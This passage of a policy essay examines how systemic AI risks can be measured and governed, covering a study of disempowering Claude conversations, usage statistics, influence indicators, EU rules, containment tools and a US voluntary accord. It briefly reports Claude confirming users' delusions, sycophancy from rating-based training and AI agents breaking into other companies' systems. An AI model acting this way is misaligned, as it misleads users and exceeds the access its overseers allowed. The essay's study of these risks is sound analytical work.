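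None of these experiments could remove Facebook from society. Suppose Facebook had made all Americans 10 points more hostile to the other party, on a 100-point scale, by changing which stories newspapers covered and which politicians succeeded. Someone who left Facebook for six weeks would still read those newspapers and choose between those politicians. The people who left and the people who stayed would both be 10 points more hostile, so the experiment would show no difference between them, just as it would if Facebook had no effect.

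The experiments are evidence against the popular theory that a feed quickly makes its reader more extreme. They provide much less evidence about slow effects, or effects that work through parties and the press. The results are consistent with those effects existing or not existing, so people who believe in them still need evidence. The experiments on chatbots and voters have the same limitation, because they measure how a conversation affects one person while the rest of society stays the same.

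### Signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude

AI companies can also look for harm in their own records. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Raymond Douglas co-wrote both this study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, but this study is about individuals. It counts people as disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

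A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

- Reality distortion is severe if, for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgement distortion is severe if the user systematically relies on Claude to decide what is right and wrong.
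- Action distortion is severe if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

Severe reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such cases a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

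Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways they seemed to regret, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then saying "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice don't always come back to say so.

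The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change of subject can't fully explain the increase. A change in who leaves ratings might explain it. Suppose 100 rated conversations include 2 worrying ones and 50 complaints about wrong answers. If a better model cuts the complaints to 10, only 60 rated conversations remain, and the worrying share rises from 2% to 3.3% even though the number of worrying conversations hasn't changed.

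Users gave the worrying conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average, which fits what happened when OpenAI trained ChatGPT on such ratings. Conversations with signs of regretted actions got fewer than average.

The severity ratings are approximate. The AI's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can mean rating a moderate case as severe. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it could not track a person who asked for a little more help every week. It could not show what people would have done without Claude, either. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave a partner might otherwise have received better or worse advice from another person.

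The largest omission from conversation logs is how AI use shifts power between people. A manager who uses Claude competently to replace ten clerks has accurate beliefs and acts on her own values, so her conversations would look healthy. The clerks have lost their jobs and some of their influence, but they do not appear in the log.

### What developers publish about use

Developers also publish more general statistics. Anthropic's latest Economic Index, from June, puts personal matters at about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends (Anthropic, 2026). It also has figures on delegation. When people write a blog post with the ordinary chat product or with Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool for programmers, the median session that produces a blog post has one instruction from a person.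 So people can delegate much more of the same task when they use a different product.

In the index's survey of about 9,700 users, those who delegate the most to AI are also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They may be right, or people with secure jobs may be more willing to delegate. Computer and mathematical workers make up about 30% of the sample but only 4% of American employment.

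OpenAI's data cover far more people but leave out much of the economy. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task at work as outside it. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, which excludes company accounts and the coding agent Codex, where heavy delegation is most likely. The two companies also sort conversations into different categories, so researchers can't simply add their figures together. Models that people run on their own computers send no records to anyone.

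Companies decide which of these statistics to release, and they have little reason to publish the most embarrassing ones. In a pilot this spring, Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups ask their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations each. The groups saw only summaries and percentages, which Anthropic first reviewed for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and similar matters, but they were free to publish inconvenient findings. Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study, mostly to hide ways around its safeguards.

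One of the groups, at Stanford University, found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. This figure cannot be compared directly with Sharma and colleagues' one in 1,300 because the two studies measured different things. Asking Claude to draft a contract, for example, is consequential but usually sensible. The Stanford group also found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations. A newspaper could use the first Stanford figure to report that people are handing over their lives to AI, or the second to report that they are firmly in charge.

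### Can anyone measure human influence?

Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to directly track people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. Economists already measure labour's share of income, but this tracks pay rather than control. Most of the other indicators the paper proposes would have to be developed.

| Proposed indicator | What exists or could be built | How it could mislead |
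|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | No standard figure; statisticians could estimate one from company accounts | It can fall because AI gets cheaper |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | No standard figure; companies could keep records or answer surveys | A person may approve decisions without judging them |
| Spending by AI without supervision | No standard figure; payment firms could label purchases by AI agents | Companies may define supervision loosely |
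| Share of popular content made by AI | Rough estimates | Detectors make mistakes, and people and AI often write together |
| Complexity of laws | Researchers can count words and cross-references | Laws can grow longer without AI, and AI can help explain them |

AI's share of GDP can understate how much AI is used, because it depends on AI's price. If companies spend $100 billion a year on AI, its price falls by 90% and they use five times as much, they will spend only $50 billion, and the indicator will halve. And if a law firm replaces its clerks with cheap software, most of the saving appears as the law firm's profit, not as income from AI.

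*The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) says that comparable worldwide data do not yet exist on which tasks people delegate to AI and how often they overrule it. It instead uses data on AI investment, adoption by companies, industrial robots and electricity use by data centres. These show that AI is spreading, but a data centre's electricity use does not show whether its AI is helping students with homework or deciding benefit claims.

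The share of decisions made by AI comes closer to what Kulveit and colleagues care about, but it is hard to define. Suppose an AI system recommends a decision on 1,000 loans and a bank officer accepts 995. On paper, the officer made every decision. She accepted so many recommendations either because they were good or because she wasn't reading them.

The second explanation becomes more likely as AI produces more, because people lack the time to read it all. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic uses AI far more than most employers, so this is a hint about the future rather than a typical case.

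The bank could test whether the officer's judgement still matters by secretly adding 20 bad recommendations to her pile. If she rejects only 2 of them, rather than 18, her signature is a formality. This test would be harder to fake than a count of human approvals. That count is subject to Goodhart's law, because a company judged on it could hire people just to click "approve".

People can also influence decisions they don't make. Shareholders, for example, can replace the people who run a company. A useful indicator would therefore track what happens when people object, such as how many appeals against AI-assisted benefit decisions succeed and how long they take. Many public offices already keep such records. A falling success rate wouldn't necessarily mean that people had lost influence, because the initial decisions might have improved.

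### Early adopters, incident reports and expert opinion

When some places adopt a technology before others, researchers can compare them with the late adopters until they adopt it too. The study of German petrol stations made this kind of comparison. If margins rise from 8 to 11 cents a litre in towns that adopt pricing software and from 8 to 9 cents in towns that don't, the software's estimated effect is 2 cents, because 1 cent of the rise happened everywhere.

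This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Cui and colleagues had to compare workers who paid for a better plan with those who didn't, only a month after the release of GPT-4, which could also write cover letters. The method works best when the groups hardly affect each other. Distant towns make a good comparison because drivers rarely cross the country for petrol, but freelancers on one website make a worse one because they compete for the same jobs. Researchers need to collect the "before" data early, because the comparison ends once every town uses AI.

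Incident databases collect reports of harm, mostly from the news. They can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, and one well-documented case can show how a failure spreads from one company to another. However, they are a poor measure of how common a problem is. If reports rise from 100 to 200 while use grows tenfold, the rate of reported incidents has fallen by 80%, but that may only reflect less press coverage. Systemic harms are also easy to miss because they often have no obvious victim or date. For example, if landlords' software keeps rents 3% too high, tenants have no specific incident to report.

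Expert surveys can cover questions that have no data or precedent, but the average answer deserves little trust because many experts rely on the same few studies. Disagreements among the experts can be more useful. When the Clark Center's finance experts disagreed about whether lending by chipmakers made the financial system more fragile, they differed partly over who would bear the losses, which regulators can check by finding out who holds the debt.

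## How can governments act on risks they cannot score?

Governments can reduce some risks without measuring them, just as they require fire exits without knowing which building will burn. Banking supervisors and stock exchanges have worked this way for years. The European Union's AI Act instead depends heavily on judgements about individual models, because it starts by identifying those considered most dangerous.

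### How the EU chooses which models to watch

A general-purpose model can fall under the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk if the computing power used to train it exceeds the Act's threshold, or if the European Commission designates it, sometimes after a warning from its scientific panel. In deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission considers its size, training data, benchmark results and reach, among other things. The Act presumes that a model's reach is large if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

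Reach is the most relevant criterion for risks that arise from interaction, because an error does more damage when more firms share it. But as Hacker and colleagues read the Act, an old model used to decide half of Europe's loans could fall outside these rules because it isn't advanced enough.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the selected models can comply. Signing is voluntary, but the EU presumes that developers who sign and follow the Code meet the duties it covers. They have to write a safety framework, assess and reduce risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. The Code specifies four risks that they must always assess:

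- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** a model makes it easier to carry out attacks with such weapons or cause accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer oversee or stop a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large or sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model distorts the behaviour of many people in ways that seriously harm them.

Each developer must also decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks these risks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Each of these people answers for only one developer's models, so none of them is responsible for what several developers' models do together.

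Hacker and colleagues object that the Code largely leaves out fundamental rights. It lists them as a type of risk that developers should consider, but not among the four they must always assess, so a developer might pay little attention to large-scale discrimination. Falling wages and overloaded public offices are not among the four either. A practical defence of the short list is that a developer can do something about a model that helps to build weapons but very little about labour's share of income.

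The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, a spokesman said the Commission could even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

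Governments need staff and information to use these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of one break-in by OpenAI's models from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai.

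### Benchmarks as an alarm

Safety benchmarks could help the EU choose which models to examine. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes examining a model if it has advanced general ability or if a safety benchmark has revealed a harmful tendency. The second condition could include a mediocre model that is unusually likely to help with cyberattacks.

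Vanschoren suggests saving money by testing in two tiers. Every general-purpose model would first undergo cheap tests of general ability, manipulation and loss of control. Only models that crossed a threshold, showed a warning sign or were meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis would then undergo expensive tests.

A benchmark can be useful as a trigger for expert review even if its scores are too crude to measure harm. Suppose that 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and an inexpensive benchmark flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the rest. It flags 8 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, so experts have to examine 27 models instead of 200. However, it misses two dangerous models, and developers might train others to pass it.

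Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are immature and that fixed ones may miss complex, unforeseen interactions. Vanschoren therefore also recommends testing by human experts, monitoring after release and updating the benchmarks about every six months. But the study's second tier still tests one model at a time for the Code's four risks, so it would not show that ten banks had bought the same model.

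### What platforms have to assess

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to covering effects on society. It sets rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Every year they must assess risks from illegal content and risks to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health and children. They must consider how their recommendation systems contribute to these risks, and they must pay for an independent audit.

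Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act handles systemic risk better than the AI Act does, partly because it does not limit such risk to the most advanced technology. They also want companies to assess AI and platforms together. For example, if a search engine adds AI-written answers, testing the model shows how often it makes mistakes, but the harm also depends on how many people see each mistake and whether they still visit other websites. At present, the AI Act generally presumes that a model built into a large platform meets the Act's requirements if the platform has complied with the Digital Services Act. This saves paperwork, but it works only if the platform looks for the new risks the model creates.

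The first rounds of assessments had mixed results. Platforms published their first reports in late 2024. European civil-society groups that reviewed them the next year complained that the reports covered users' harmful posts much more than the platforms' own design, and included too little data to show whether the remedies worked.

The duty to assess risks allowed the Commission to act against TikTok without proving how many people its app would harm. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first giving the Commission an assessment of whether it might be addictive. The Commission opened a case, TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and by August it had agreed to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

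The assessments did less to protect Romania's presidential election that November. A court annulled the first round after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for its winner. It is still unclear how many votes the campaign changed, but more than a year of formal risk assessment had not prevented the dispute.

### Tools that need no forecast

Some rules limit the damage from a failure without anyone having to estimate how likely it is.

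| Tool | Failure it contains | Main cost | Who might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank stress tests | Banks collapsing after a shock | Banks need more capital, which can make loans dearer | Lenders that are not banks |
| Trading halts | Sales that trigger more sales | Investors cannot sell when they most want to | Traders who move to markets without halts |
| Several AI suppliers | One model's error hitting everyone | Some users get a worse model, and switching is expensive | Suppliers that resell the same model |
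| Limits on submissions | A few senders flooding an office | People with several genuine cases wait longer | People with false identities |
| Thresholds for AI use in public bodies | Officials losing the ability to check or replace AI | Staff time | Agencies that count a click as a human decision |

In a stress test, a supervisor describes a severe shock and calculates whether each bank would survive it. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and $9 billion of capital, and must keep at least $4.5 billion of capital. If errors by its lending model cost it 5% of its loans, it has only $4 billion of capital left, so it should raise another $500 million in advance. A supervisor could apply the same shock to every bank that uses the model and count how many would fall below their required capital at once.

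In 2009, American regulators stress-tested 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total, which helped restore confidence. But a stress test's usefulness depends on the shock regulators imagine. Ireland's two largest banks passed a European test in July 2010, but the country needed an international rescue that November, largely because of its banks.

Trading halts give people time to step in. After the flash crash of 2010, American regulators introduced price limits for individual shares. Shares in most large companies can trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If a share's price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%.

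Trading halts can also cause the panic they are supposed to stop, because investors who fear being unable to sell later may rush to sell before a halt begins. Many investors apparently did this in January 2016, when China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. The markets closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then dropped the rule. The size of the fall that triggers a halt therefore matters a great deal.

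Having several suppliers protects banks from a shared error only if the models make different mistakes, and, as in the example of ten banks, it can make failures at a smaller group of banks more likely. A cheaper option is to require each bank to keep a tested fallback, such as an older model or enough trained loan officers to handle urgent cases. An EU law that has applied since 2025 already requires banks to keep a register of their technology suppliers, which could help supervisors see which banks depend on which suppliers.

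Limits on submissions may still leave an office with many letters to read. If 10,000 residents may each write once a month, it could receive about 500 letters per working day. Charging a fee would reduce the number further, but may deter people with valid cases. Britain introduced fees of up to £1,200 for employment tribunal cases in 2013, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The share of claims that succeeded did not rise, which suggests that the fees did not mainly deter weak ones. The Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they kept people from getting justice. An office could instead handle each person's first letter before anyone's second, which would not burden people with only one case.

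Thresholds for public bodies would depend on how officials use AI rather than on how advanced it is. For example, a benefits agency that lets AI prepare more than half of its decisions could be required to have officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation, and to keep enough staff to continue working if the AI breaks down.

A sudden rise in volume could also trigger checks. In 2016, Australia automated its comparison of welfare recipients' reported income with tax records. The number of people asked to explain a discrepancy rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The method wrongly assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight, and the government later had to repay or cancel debts for more than 400,000 people. No test of advanced capabilities would have caught such simple software, but a rule requiring checks after a tenfold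 increase in volume would have applied.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that organisations that use AI should assess their own uses of it, not systemic risks. This is sensible because a benefits office can check its own decisions but cannot see what every other office is doing, so someone else has to assess the risks across all of them. The essay compares fixing one component at a time to only building better levees after Hurricane Katrina, even though weak public services and crumbling infrastructure also contributed to the deaths.

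These tools would do little about pricing programs that quietly keep prices high or a slow fall in workers' share of income, because neither involves a sudden failure to contain.

### The White House accord

The United States has chosen to rely on voluntary promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

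In December, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

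The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But systemic risks can arise even when every system works as intended. An assistant that books ten restaurant tables for a customer would pass the audit, as would a pricing program that finds the most profitable price. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls concentrate on keeping models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. That is a reasonable priority after this year's break-ins, but it is a different problem from systemic risk.

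The accord could still help indirectly. An internal team could study its company's records for signs that many users are becoming dependent on AI, as Anthropic's researchers have done. An auditor hired by several companies could put their models in the same simulated market, or check whether they make the same mistakes. The companies would have to agree, and may not want a competitor's auditor to learn so much about them.

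*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 safety measures. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, and 70% to 91% said the same of reporting incidents and sharing security information. But the survey measured opinions rather than results. It also assumed that the law would require the measures and that competent regulators would oversee them, which is not true of the accord.

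A narrow audit requirement can achieve very little. New York City has required audits of AI hiring tools since 2023, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says the law seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law.

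Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that auditors need checking too. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the concern is reasonable when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

### Acting early or waiting

The case for waiting is that early rules may target the wrong thing. The AI Act's computing threshold, for example, may miss a widely used model trained with less computing power. Rules also delay useful products, and large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than smaller competitors. After the flash crash, regulators could study what had happened and design trading halts to fit. Waiting had done little harm, since most prices soon recovered.

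The case for precaution is strongest when a harm would be large and hard to reverse. Waiting for the financial crisis of 2008 was far more expensive than acting earlier would have been. Regulators introduced much tougher stress tests afterwards, but American unemployment still reached 10%.

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year, and researchers need two years to find out whether a danger is real. There is a 20% chance that it is, and if so, it does $4 billion of damage a year unless the rule prevents it. Acting now costs $2 billion over the two years and waiting costs $1.6 billion on average, so waiting is slightly cheaper. But if two years of delay would make the harm permanent, at a total cost of $50 billion, waiting costs $10 billion on average.

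Nobody can score most systemic risks, but governments can often judge whether a harm would be reversible. Restaurants can reverse a change to their booking rules within weeks, while an agency that has dismissed its experienced staff may need years to replace them. The philosopher David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change when we know least about its effects, and that by the time we know more, people depend on it.

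Rules can become hard to reverse too, because companies that have paid to comply may want to keep them as a barrier to new competitors. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by making a rule expire after a few years unless they renew it. They can also start with cheap measures that are useful whether or not the danger is real, such as recording which banks use which models and collecting data before AI spreads further.

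This year the EU postponed the AI Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. These uses include deciding who qualifies for public benefits. In the meantime, benefits offices can keep replacing staff with AI, a change that could be among the hardest to reverse.
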